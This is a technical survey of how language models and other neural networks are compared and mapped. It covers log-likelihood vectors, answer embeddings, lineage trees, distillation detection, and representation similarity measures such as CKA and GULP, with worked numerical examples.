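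The probe texts came from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with its copyrighted parts removed. The researchers cut documents into chunks of up to 1,024 bytes and drew 10,000 at random from about 5.7 million. The chunks fall into 17 categories, including mathematics papers, program code, patents and emails. Because a few extremely low log-likelihoods could dominate the distances, the researchers raised the lowest 2% of values to a common floor.

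The t-SNE map used a perplexity of 30. Models of the same type, such as Llama 2, Mistral or Gemma, tended to form their own regions. Models for writing code appeared in one area, even though they came from several developers.

In a second version of the map, the researchers coloured each model by the text category for which it scored highest relative to the other models. Neighbouring models often had the same category, and the area with the code models matched the categories for GitHub and Stack Exchange, two websites with a lot of code. The colouring helps to interpret the map, but it isn't independent evidence of groups, because the colours and positions come from the same log-likelihoods. Model types and benchmark scores are a better test because they aren't derived from the log-likelihood vectors.

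The centred vectors have 10,000 entries each, but 42 dimensions capture 90% of their variation and 82 capture 95%. A map has only two dimensions, so the researchers also listed nearest neighbours by the original centred distances. They converted the KL estimates to bits per byte, the extra bits needed to encode each byte of text from one model using the other's probabilities.

| Model | Nearest neighbour | Tenth-nearest neighbour |
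|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Another upload of Llama 3 8B (0.000005) | Hermes 2 Theta Llama 3 8B (0.33) |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B, base | DeepSeek MoE 16B, base (0.19) | Medichat Llama 3 8B (1.72) |
| CodeGemma 2B | DeepSeek Coder 1.3B Instruct (2.46) | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, base (4.87) |

The distance from CodeGemma to its nearest neighbour is more than seven times the distance from Llama 3 to its tenth-nearest. A t-SNE map can hide this difference, so the compact area of code models is poor evidence for Oyama and colleagues' view that these models are notably similar.

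The value of 2.46 is also too large to take literally. A mean log-likelihood between −700 and −500 nats means that encoding the texts in full takes only 0.7 to 1.0 bits per byte. If two models were both close to the distribution of the texts, as the formula assumes, using the wrong one could hardly add more than twice that many bits.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Models with similar benchmark scores also tended to lie close together. To measure this, Oyama and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict the scores of 996 models from their centred vectors. Without the penalty, a regression with 10,000 inputs could fit these scores perfectly and still predict the scores of new models badly.

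The scores covered six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and arithmetic. The researchers divided the models into five groups and predicted the scores of each group from the other four, keeping all models of one type in the same group. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.953 for the six-test average and between 0.884 and 0.946 for the individual tests.

Keeping types together matters because a fine-tuned model usually scores much like its original. An earlier version of the paper, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025), did not keep types together in its folds and reported a correlation of 0.976. Even the lower figure may be slightly too high, because models with different type labels can share an ancestor, which may put nearly identical models on both sides of the split.

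The mean log-likelihood alone had a correlation of only 0.395 with the average score. The pattern of log-likelihoods across texts therefore predicts benchmark performance much better than their mean does. This may be because models that do well on a science test, for example, also assign relatively high likelihoods to scientific papers.

The regression also predicted the mean log-likelihood, with a correlation of 0.989, even though centring had removed it from the vectors. Better and worse models evidently differ in which texts they predict well, so removing the mean doesn't remove the effect of model quality. As with image classifiers, two models may be close on a centred map because they are about equally good.

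### Data leakage on a map

Some of the 1,018 models were trained on the Pile, so their training data probably included many of the probe texts. This data leakage can raise a model's log-likelihoods above what its general ability would produce.

Oyama and colleagues compared two copies of the map. One marked the models whose published descriptions named the Pile as training data. The other showed how far each model's mean log-likelihood exceeded its average benchmark score, after converting both to a common scale. The models marked on the first copy were largely those with a high excess on the second. Models trained on the Pile therefore predicted the probe texts unusually well for their benchmark performance, which explains part of the weak correlation of 0.395.

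This check needs a second measure of ability because a high log-likelihood alone could equally mean that a model is very good. The mismatch between the two measures could also have a cause other than leakage. For example, a model may have learned general text well but never learned to answer test questions. Leakage is the more likely explanation here because the researchers knew which models had the Pile in their training data.

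Centring only partly protects against leakage. Subtracting the mean removes the effect if leakage raises a model's log-likelihood by the same amount on every text, but not if the model has memorised particular texts. Suppose that model 1 in the earlier example had seen text 3 during training and gave it −110 instead of −140. The differences from model 2 would be 10, 6 and 44, and the estimated KL divergence would rise from 5.3 to 145 nats. Oyama and colleagues argue that the centred map is robust to contamination as long as all the models remain close to p₀, but heavy memorisation would break that condition. Using probe texts written after the models' training ended would be safer.

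### What the models in a cluster have in common

Models in a cluster may share an ancestor, training data, a tokeniser or a size. Models that share one of these usually share others, so a cluster rarely shows which of them made the models similar. For example, nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B have Llama 3 in their names. Descent is the obvious explanation, but fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 generally also inherit its tokeniser, its size and the effects of its original training data.

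Shared weights can keep models close. Oyama and colleagues made 36 models by mixing, in different proportions, the weights of Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna 7B, another chat model made from Llama 2. The mixtures formed a regular grid in weight space, and the grid was still recognisable on a PCA map of their centred log-likelihood vectors. The three original models come from one model, so their hidden units are already in matching order, unlike those of separately trained models.

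However, direct descent isn't always the strongest influence on how close two models are. The nearest model to DeepSeek LLM 7B is DeepSeek MoE 16B, at 0.19 bits per byte, while its own chat version is at 0.36. DeepSeek trained the MoE model separately, with a different design and more than twice as many parameters. The two are probably so close because their training data is similar, although a common tokeniser may contribute.

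CodeGemma is the clearest case in which the subject of later training data outweighs ancestry. Google made it by training its general model Gemma further on code, but its ten nearest neighbours are all code models based on originals from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Salesforce and the BigCode project, not on Gemma. The models have different tokenisers and range from about 1 to 7 billion parameters, so neither tokeniser nor size explains the grouping.

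The tokeniser's effect is harder to determine. The 287 models that share Llama 2's tokeniser include pairs that are very far apart, so a shared tokeniser isn't enough to make models similar. It could still bring them somewhat closer, since it affects how a model divides its probability among possible continuations. Measuring this effect would require training the same model design on the same data with two tokenisers.

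The clusters on the t-SNE map also depend on which models are in the collection. At a perplexity of 30, a popular model and its 50 fine-tuned versions can form a separate cluster even if the gap to the next family is small. The checkpoints from one training run can do the same.

### Choosing the texts

The probe set determines which differences the map can show. Oyama and colleagues suggest adding more code to the probe set to distinguish code models from one another. A text on which all the models have nearly the same centred log-likelihood adds almost nothing to any distance. In the worked example, text 1 adds nothing, so dropping it would not change the sum of squares.

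*Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models* (2025), by some of the same researchers, builds on this by using the variance of a text's likelihood across models to measure its importance. Sampling high-variance texts more often can give a usable estimate of the distances between models from fewer texts, provided that the analyst gives those texts less weight to compensate. Otherwise, the sample would exaggerate the distances.

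A further extension by the group, *Establishing a scale for Kullback-Leibler divergence in language models across various settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2026), concerns the scale of the distances. A value such as 0.19 bits per byte is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart models usually are.

### Maps of responses to prompts

The 2025 map describes how models predict isolated chunks of text, but people mostly use language models to respond to prompts. In their 2026 paper, Oyama and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood of a text with log p(y|x), the log-likelihood of a response y given a prompt x. The responses are fixed in advance from a public dataset, so every model receives the same inputs. The squared distance between two models' centred vectors approximates twice the KL divergence between their response distributions, averaged over the prompts.

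They mapped 552 models of up to 70 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts and responses from Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset. The t-SNE map again used raw vectors, and the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families again formed coherent regions. The new vectors predicted benchmark scores only slightly better than the old ones, with an average correlation of 0.901 against 0.884 over five tests and 438 models.

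The main benefit is that the analyst can change the prompts and see where the models move. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, repeated every prompt, or did both. Each change moved most models in a similar direction, and the effect of both together was close to the sum of the separate effects. The median error of this sum was 6% of the model's distance from the average position before any change. The error could be a larger percentage of the movement itself.

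A response can also be likely for reasons unrelated to the prompt, such as a common opening phrase. To reduce this influence, they subtracted the log-likelihood of the response after an empty prompt:

log p(y|x) − log p(y)

This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between prompt and response. If a response has a log-likelihood of −80 after its prompt and −180 after an empty one, the PMI is 100 nats. Strictly, p(y) should be the average probability of the response over all prompts, but using an empty prompt takes less compute. Across 26 models, the mean PMI calculated with the empty prompt had a correlation of 0.81 with an estimate based on shuffled prompts.

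PMI seems to reveal similarities in training data. The researchers compared models before and after further training on either the Tulu 3 or the Infinity-Instruct dataset. The table gives the mean PMI, in nats, before and after this training.

| Models compared | Training data added | Tulu 3 texts | Infinity-Instruct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B, SFT and DPO versions | Tulu 3 | 97.3 → 99.6 | 45.3 → 38.1 |
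| SmolLM2 1.7B and SmolTulu | Tulu 3 | 78.2 → 112.4 | 50.3 → 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Teleut 7B | Tulu 3 | 78.5 → 84.3 | 52.9 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B and its Infinity-Instruct version | Infinity-Instruct | 70.1 → 68.5 | 46.9 → 47.3 |

In all eight comparisons, the mean PMI rose on texts from the training dataset and fell on texts from the other one. The mean log-likelihood of the responses followed this pattern in six. On the PMI map, models trained on the same dataset also tended to lie closer together when the probe texts came from that dataset than when they came from the other one. Since the models trained on Tulu 3 descend from three different families, this grouping would reflect shared data rather than shared ancestry. The evidence is thin because it rests on four pairs of models and a visual comparison of maps. Oyama and colleagues also report that the advantage of PMI was not consistent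 across their analyses.

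## Maps of language models from the answers they give

The log-likelihood method requires the probability that a model assigns to a text. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keep the weights private and offer access through an API, which returns answers to prompts but often not these probabilities. An analyst can still send every model the same prompts and compare the answers.

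To measure the distance between two answers, the analyst first turns each into a vector, or list of numbers, using an embedding model, a separate network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. "The film was dull" and "That movie bored me" share no words, but their vectors should be close. The analyst then joins a model's answer vectors for all the prompts into one list, called the model's output vector.

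### Three distances between sets of answers

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared 32 models from six families: eight Claude models, four Gemini models, and five each from GPT, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts once. The prompts came from 13 public benchmarks on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turned each answer into 4,096 numbers, so each model's output vector has about 41 million entries.

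The simplest of their three distances is the mean per-prompt distance. If e(m, i) is the vector of model m's answer to prompt i, and N is the number of prompts, it is

D(m, m′) = (1/N) Σ ‖e(m, i) − e(m′, i)‖

This average does not depend on how the differences are spread over the prompts. Two models that differ by 4 on each of four prompts are as far apart as two that differ by 16 on one prompt and not at all on the other three.

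The second distance starts from the same per-prompt distances but doesn't weight them equally. The 32 models form 496 pairs, and each pair has a list of 10,000 distances, one per prompt. The distance between two models is their pair's score on the first principal component of these lists, after rescaling. A prompt gets a large weight if it separates some pairs much more than others, and no weight if it separates every pair equally. The score ignores variation along the other components.

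The third measure, the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy, compares the layouts of the two models' answers. For each model, the analyst makes a table C of the differences between its own answers, where each entry is one minus the cosine of the angle between two answer vectors. An algorithm then searches for the matching between the two models' answers that makes the tables agree best:

GW(m, m′) = min Σ (C(a, b) − C′(c, d))² π(a, c) π(b, d)

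Here C and C′ are the two tables, and π(a, c) is the weight with which the matching links answer a of the first model to answer c of the second. The sum runs over all a, b, c and d. Linked answers don't have to be answers to the same prompt. If two models gave the same set of answers but to different prompts, the discrepancy between them would be zero, even if one of them answered an arithmetic question with a poem. Rotating all of one model's answer vectors together doesn't change the discrepancy either. The search takes a lot of computation, so Qiao and colleagues used only 256 of the prompts.

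| Distance | What it ignores | Models with a nearest neighbour from their own family | Rank correlation with the mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per prompt | How differences are spread over prompts | 21 of 32 | 1.00 |
| PCA-compressed | All but the main pattern of disagreement | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | Which prompt each answer belongs to | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

All three distances recover family structure, since only about 5 of the 32 models would have a nearest neighbour from their own family by chance. The structure is weakest in the Gromov-Wasserstein results, where Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs with Qwen3.7 Max and a Claude Opus model pairs with GPT-5.2.

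GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini are the closest pair, with a mean distance of 6.8, although they came out more than two years apart. GPT-2, from 2019, is the clearest outlier, with an average distance of 88.5 from the other models. The second outlier, Qwen2.5 72B, is harder to explain because it is a capable model from 2024. It may format its answers unusually, or something may have gone wrong when the researchers collected them. Reading a sample of the answers would probably reveal the cause.

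The main map uses metric MDS. Qiao and colleagues also mapped the mean distances with t-SNE, at a perplexity of 5, and with UMAP. The families stayed together on all three maps, so the grouping is not an artefact of one projection. But all three maps use the same distances, so their agreement doesn't test whether those distances are a good measure of behaviour.

### What the distances depend on

The choice of embedding model could matter a great deal, because it determines which differences between answers count. An embedding model from Qwen's developer might also be biased towards Qwen models. Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis with three embedding models from developers that had no model in the study, one of them 73 times smaller than the original. The new distances had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the old ones. Depending on the embedding model, 19 to 22 models had a nearest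 neighbour from their own family, and the same two models were outliers each time. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one embedding model, but all four could share a bias, such as giving too much weight to tone or layout.

They also tested the effect of reducing each answer to a single vector. They kept the vectors of all the answer's tokens instead of averaging them, and compared two answers by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the average similarity between tokens within the first answer, plus the same average within the second, minus twice the average similarity between tokens of different answers. These distances had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the mean distance.

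The mix of prompts also affects the map. Only 421 of the 10,000 prompts ask for program code. If one model's answers to these were 50 units further from another model's, the mean distance between the two models would rise by 2.1. The map would hardly show this change, even though a programmer might find the models very different.

Answer length can separate models that agree. One model may reply "B" to a multiple-choice question, while another reasons for a page before choosing B. Their vectors differ even though the answers are equally correct. The embedding model processes only the first 1,024 tokens, so the vector for a long answer may not reflect its conclusion. Few answers were that long. In a sample of 2,400, the median was 80 tokens and only 4.5% exceeded 512. Length can also reveal which model wrote an answer. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) shortens long answers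 before comparing models, so that the task can't be solved using length alone.

Random sampling adds to the measured distance between models. A language model usually chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers to every prompt, and their vectors are 10 apart. Two runs of this model would give different answers half the time, so the mean distance between the runs would be about 5. Using more prompts would make this figure more precise but wouldn't reduce it.

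Collecting several answers to each prompt and averaging their vectors solves this problem. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) and *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) take this approach and map the models with MDS. With enough answers, the distance between two runs of the same model approaches zero. However, averaging hides variation within a model's answers, so a model that always gives a middling answer may look the same as one that alternates between extremes.

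### Are the families becoming more alike?

Qiao and colleagues found that newer models tend to be closer to models from other families. The correlation between a model's release date and its mean distance from other families was −0.52, so the date accounts for about 27% of the variation in that distance. The trend appeared with all three distance measures and all four embedding models. The researchers call it descriptive evidence of convergence and don't claim to know the cause.

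The uneven spread of release dates is one reason to treat the trend with caution. Thirty of the 32 models came out between April 2024 and early 2026, while GPT-2 is much older than the rest and much further from them. A single outlier can strongly affect a correlation, so the trend needs recalculating without GPT-2. Fourteen release dates are approximate, but errors of a few months probably matter less.

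If the trend holds without GPT-2, it could still have causes other than developers copying one another. Most of the prompts have a correct answer, and newer models probably give it more often. As with image classifiers, accurate models must agree more than inaccurate ones. Newer models may also vary less from one run to the next, which would reduce their distance from every other model even if their average answers hadn't changed. Separating these explanations would require several answers per prompt and a comparison limited to questions that both models get right, or to open-ended requests with no correct answer.

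Qiao and colleagues also prove that two models must answer similarly if they learned from similar target distributions, fit them closely, and saw enough prompts like the test prompts in training. This would explain convergence if all developers trained on increasingly similar data. But nobody outside the companies can check whether closed models meet these conditions, so the theorem describes a possible cause of convergence without showing that it is the actual one.

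### PhyloLM and the tree of descent

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of an earlier model, so a model family has an ancestry. Biologists reconstruct the ancestry of species from genetic differences, and *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies their methods to language models. It treats a model as a population, the beginning of a text as a gene, and the possible continuations as the gene's variants.

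Yax and colleagues used 128 text beginnings from mathematical web pages, cut off after 20 to 100 characters, and a second set from program code. Each model continued each beginning 32 times. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, to allow for different tokenisers. If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of beginning g that start with the characters a, the similarity between two models is

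S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum covers all beginnings and continuations. The distance, which geneticists call Nei's distance, is −ln S. For a single beginning with two continuations, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in one model and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other give a similarity of 0.94 and a distance of 0.06. If the models never give the same continuation, the similarity is zero and the distance is infinite. With too few samples, this can happen even when their probabilities are similar.

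Yax and colleagues turned the distances into a tree with neighbour joining, which starts with every model as a separate leaf and repeatedly joins the pair of branches that keeps the total branch length as short as possible. They tested the method on five fine-tuned descendants of Mistral 7B with known ancestry. It recovered the correct branching pattern from both sets of text, but misplaced the root when the text was program code. The test is encouraging but small, because five leaves allow only 15 unrooted trees in which every junction has three branches.

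The full study covered 111 open and 45 closed models. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups. OPT, Pythia, Falcon and some GPT-3 models were more mixed, although different organisations had trained them separately. Yax and colleagues think this is probably because of the training data, since at least some of these models were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. Fine-tuning can also move a model away from its original. On program code, Falcon 7B was closer to Falcon 40B, which its developer trained from scratch, than to its own fine-tuned version.

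Chat interfaces cause a further problem for closed models because they add markers to the prompt, so the model continues a different text from the one the analyst sent. When Yax and colleagues queried Mistral 7B both directly and through a chat API, the two results did not appear close to each other. They therefore drew separate trees for the 31 closed models they could reach only through a chat API.

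### LLM DNA

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare complete answers, as Qiao and colleagues do, but aim to recover ancestry. They define a model's DNA as a short vector whose distances approximately preserve differences in behaviour. If d(f, g) is the difference between the outputs of models f and g over all possible inputs, and τ is a model's DNA, there must be positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that

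c₁ d(f, g) ≤ ‖τ(f) − τ(g)‖ ≤ c₂ d(f, g)

In practice, the method takes 100 prompts from each of six public datasets, embeds each model's answers and joins the vectors. It then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix of random numbers to shorten it to 128 entries, which form the model's "DNA". At this length, random projection preserves distances with a typical error of about 6%. Unlike PCA, it doesn't depend on which models are in the collection, so adding a model leaves the others' DNA unchanged.

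Wu and colleagues prove that a model's descendants inherit similar DNA, but they define evolution as any change that keeps behaviour within a set distance of the original. The theorem therefore shows that models with similar behaviour have similar DNA. It does not show that fine-tuning preserves behaviour, so whether DNA reveals ancestry has to be tested experimentally.

Wu and colleagues used 305 models in their main experiment. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, documents 83 pairs in which one model derives from the other. The researchers added 83 random pairs, which they treated as unrelated, and trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs to tell the two kinds apart. The table gives the classifier's AUC on the remaining pairs. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a related pair above an unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

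| Basis for the prediction | All models | Models with the same tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the models share a developer | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| PhyloLM distances | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| LLM DNA, with three embedding models | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.93 to 0.96 |

LLM DNA did best in both tests, but the first is easy because most random pairs come from different families. The second, limited to models with Qwen2's tokeniser, is closer to the problem an investigator would face. Prompts made of random words worked as well as the real questions, with an AUC of 0.987, so related models evidently respond in similar ways even to meaningless text.

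Wu and colleagues argue that many of the classifier's false alarms are real relationships missing from the website. Some are plausible, such as the one between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, which come from the same developer. But their list of undocumented relationships also pairs a small coding model based on Qwen3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and with Llama 3 8B. These pairs look more like ordinary errors, or models that answer similarly for some reason other than descent.

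In another test, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on mathematics problems. Its DNA moved by 0.69 after 10 examples and by only 0.80 after 10,000. Their standard settings sample answers at random, which may account for much of the first jump. Comparing two runs of the unchanged model would show how much.

### Trees compared with t-SNE maps

Wu and colleagues drew the 305 models both as a t-SNE map and as a tree. On the map, models from the same family cluster together, and most of the detail is in which models lie near each other. For example, Vicuna 7B v1.1 lies among the original Llama models, and Orca 2 13B lies among the Llama chat models. Wu and colleagues take these positions as a hint of which Llama version each model came from.

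Long distances in a tree are also meaningful, because the length of the path between two leaves approximates the measured distance between the models. t-SNE mostly discards long distances. However, neighbour joining produces a tree from any table of distances, whether or not the models have a common ancestor. It also puts every model at the tip of a branch, so Mistral 7B, for example, appears beside its descendants instead of at the point where they separate. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) makes this criticism of PhyloLM, and adds that its tree has no root and so can't show which model came first. MoTHer, an earlier method that recovers the direction of descent, needs the models' weights.

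Wu and colleagues place the root of their tree halfway along its longest path. This is reasonable if all branches change at about the same speed, but Wu and colleagues also conclude from the tree that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama. If that is true, the root may be in the wrong place, and the apparent progression from older to newer models is weaker evidence than it looks.

A simple calculation on four models at a time can test whether the distances between them fit a tree. Four models can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a perfect tree, the two largest sums are equal, so half the difference between them measures the departure from a tree. Qiao and colleagues found an average departure of 1.5% of the largest distance between any two models, and a maximum of 12.5%. The maximum departure is about 14 units, twice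 the distance between the two closest models, so a tree could seriously misrepresent some close relationships. Even a small departure doesn't prove that models are related by descent, because unrelated models that are all equally far apart fit a star-shaped tree perfectly.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the distribution of a single output token. The nearest neighbour indicated the correct family for 59.5% of 163 models, against 18.4% by chance. Cutting a tree of the models into 19 groups barely recovered the families, scoring 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was partly because 17 models from unrelated developers shared the label "other". Even so, an analyst who wants to know a model's family would do better to start with its closest neighbours than with the main branches.

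### Descent and imitation

Neither picture can easily represent a model with two sources. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's answers but may start from a different model's weights, so it can descend from one model and imitate another. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) separates descent from imitation by counting models as having the same origin only if they share a specific starting checkpoint and at least one of them comes from further training of it. Under this strict definition, learning from a teacher's answers doesn't make the student the teacher's descendant.

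DeepSeek made its distilled Qwen models by training Qwen models on answers from its own model, R1. On Wu and colleagues' map, they lie near the Qwen3 models, which suggests that a model's origin affects its position more than the model it was trained to imitate. But the study included only models of up to 70 billion parameters, and R1 has 671 billion, so the map can't show whether the distilled models are even closer to R1. Qwen3 and the distilled models also both write out their reasoning, which Wu and colleagues count as part of the answer, so they may be close partly because their answers have the same format.

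A better test measures how the student moved. Suppose the original model is 10 units from the teacher, and the student is 7 from the teacher and 4 from the original. The student's nearest neighbour is still the original model, but training has brought it 3 units closer to the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) likewise uses the models before distillation as its baseline. On two sets of prompts, its score for similarity to R1 rose for two distilled Qwen models and for all twelve models that other developers later trained from them. Traces of a teacher can therefore survive further training, although the twelve are not independent cases because they descend from only two students.

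*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* also uses the student's original model as a reference, to identify the teacher from a list of candidates. It warns that most leading models may already have learned from one another's answers, so it is hard to find pairs that are certainly unrelated. Other methods need either more than the models' answers or much more computation. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the student's weights. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains a substitute model on the answers of each model under study and compares the substitutes' internal workings. It detected distillation from R1 with 100% accuracy, but the students were all versions of one small model.

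For most closed models, outsiders don't know the original model, so they can't measure how far it moved. Yax and colleagues found that Claude 3 models resembled Google's models when continuing program code. They guess that either the developers used similar code for training or one model learned from data that another had generated. The distances fit both explanations, and choosing between them would require training records or access to the weights.

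## Maps built from internal activations

An output map shows which networks give similar answers, but not how they represent their inputs internally. With access to the weights, an analyst can record the activations in a hidden layer and draw a map in which each point is one network's representation of the probe set. Hidden units don't correspond from one network to another, so the analyst can't compare two networks simply by subtracting their activations.

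### Meta-SNE

Chris Olah's essay *Visualizing Representations* avoids this problem by comparing the distances between inputs. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of t-SNE, named the method meta-SNE. It has four steps:

1. Run every network on the same probe set and record the activations in one layer.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between every pair of inputs.
3. Join these distances into one vector per network.
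4. Apply t-SNE to the vectors.

We can see why this works by passing the inputs 0, 1 and 2 through the earlier two-unit network, f(x) = 2σ(x) + 3σ(1 − x), where σ is ReLU. The table gives the hidden activations for the original layer and three altered versions of it.

| Hidden layer | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Distances 0–1, 0–2, 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.41, 2.24, 1 |
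| Units swapped | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 1.41, 2.24, 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 1.41) | 1.41, 2.24, 1 |
| First unit multiplied by ten | (0, 1) | (10, 0) | (20, 0) | 10.05, 20.02, 10 |

Swapping the units or rotating the layer changes all three points in the same way, so the distances between them stay the same. The next layer can undo either change, so the network's output can stay the same too. A ReLU layer can't produce the negative value in the rotated version, but other kinds of layer can.

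Rescaling a ReLU unit needn't affect the output either, but it does change the vector. Dividing each vector by its length would not undo this change, because the vector's proportions change as well as its overall scale. Meta-SNE can therefore separate two networks that compute the same function in essentially the same way.

The vector's length depends on the number of inputs, not the number of hidden units, so an analyst can compare layers of different widths. However, the vector grows quickly with the number of inputs. The 10,000 MNIST test images give about 50 million distances, 500 times the number of values in the output vectors that Erhan and colleagues used.

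### What equal distances establish

Olah suggested using such a map to follow a network during training. If its representation moved towards a cluster of networks trained with too high a learning rate (the size of each weight update), the researcher could lower the rate. He also claimed the map would let researchers ask whether two models with comparable results do similar things internally.

The map partly addresses this question by showing whether inputs that are close together in one model's layer are also close together in the other's. But models with equal distances may still compute differently. The network g(x) = σ(x) − σ(1 − x) has the same hidden units as f, so the two have identical distance vectors, but f(0) is 3 and g(0) is −1. Models with comparable results can't have outputs this different, but they may still rely on different parts of the same representation or have reached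 it by different steps in earlier layers. Mapping several layers would reveal some of these differences, but not how each layer uses the one before it.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most common ways to score the similarity of two representations. It also compares relationships between inputs, but uses dot products instead of distances. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for another layer. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version, as Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, give it, is

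CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The same number comes from taking the dot product of every pair of inputs in each layer, flattening the two resulting tables into vectors, and calculating the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the tables match apart from their overall scale. For a map, √(2 − 2 CKA) is a suitable distance, because it is the ordinary distance between the two flattened tables after scaling each to length one.

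Like meta-SNE, CKA is unaffected by reordering or rotating the units. It also stays the same when all the activations are multiplied by the same number, but not when only one unit's activations are. In the example with three inputs, multiplying the first unit by ten gives a CKA of 0.99 with the original layer, and multiplying the second unit by ten gives 0.86. The second change has more effect because the second unit originally varied less, and CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most.

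CKA scores also depend on the probe set. When Li and Scheidegger compared the layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using photographs from one class at a time, the scores between layers differed from class to class.

### GULP

A CKA of 0.86 has no obvious practical meaning. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) proposed a distance that relates to the predictions a representation supports. Suppose someone uses ridge regression to predict some quantity from one network's activations, and then from another's. If the two sets of predictions are similar whatever the quantity, the representations are equally useful for this kind of prediction.

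The definition takes the largest difference over all possible targets:

d(φ, ψ) = max √E[(βᵀφ(x) − γᵀψ(x))²]

Here φ(x) and ψ(x) are the two networks' activations for input x, after centring and scaling, and β and γ are the coefficients that ridge regression finds for the same target. E is the average over inputs, and the maximum covers all targets up to a fixed size. To calculate the distance, Boix-Adserà and colleagues use

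d² = E[(φ(x)ᵀ(A + λI)⁻¹φ(x′) − ψ(x)ᵀ(B + λI)⁻¹ψ(x′))²]

where x and x′ are independent inputs, A and B are the covariance matrices of the two representations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. As in CKA, this compares a table of similarities between inputs, but the inverse matrices reduce the weight of the directions that vary most.

The second formula is an upper bound on the first, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues treat the two as equal. If each network has a single hidden unit and the two units are uncorrelated, the second formula gives a squared distance twice the true maximum. The second formula is closer to an average over random targets. A small value still guarantees similar predictions, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the method's main use.

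With λ = 0, GULP matches canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores any reversible linear change to a layer, including rescaling a single unit. With a large λ, it behaves more like CKA. For any λ above zero, the distance is zero only if one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the GULP distance on 37 pretrained image classifiers. They gave 5,000 images random labels, fitted a ridge regression to predict the labels from each network's activations, and measured how much the predictions differed between networks on other images. For each ridge penalty λ, GULP with the same λ ranked pairs of networks by this difference more accurately than CKA or CCA did. GULP failed to predict the differences when they replaced linear regression with logistic regression, which predicts classes, so its guarantee doesn't extend to every use of a representation.

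They also used t-SNE to map these classifiers by their last hidden layer's activations on 10,000 ImageNet training images. Networks of the same design tended to cluster. GULP with λ = 1 separated residual networks from EfficientNets and ConvNeXts more clearly than CKA did. A hierarchical clustering of the original distances showed the same separation, so t-SNE didn't create it. But networks of the same design may also share training methods, so architecture may not be the only cause.

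Another experiment used MDS to map fully connected networks of different widths and depths trained on MNIST. With a penalty of λ = 10⁻⁶, the layout mainly reflected the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions in which they vary). With λ = 10⁻², it mainly reflected depth, and the widest networks of each depth lay closest together. Both maps showed the same networks, so the difference came from the penalty alone.

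### Recurrent networks that differ on one map and agree on another

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues mapped the same recurrent networks using two different properties of their hidden activity. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time, combining each new input with its hidden state (the activations left from the previous step) to produce the next state.

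The researchers trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four regularisation settings. One task was to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. Another was to produce a sine wave of a requested frequency, and the third was to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another. All the networks achieved low error.

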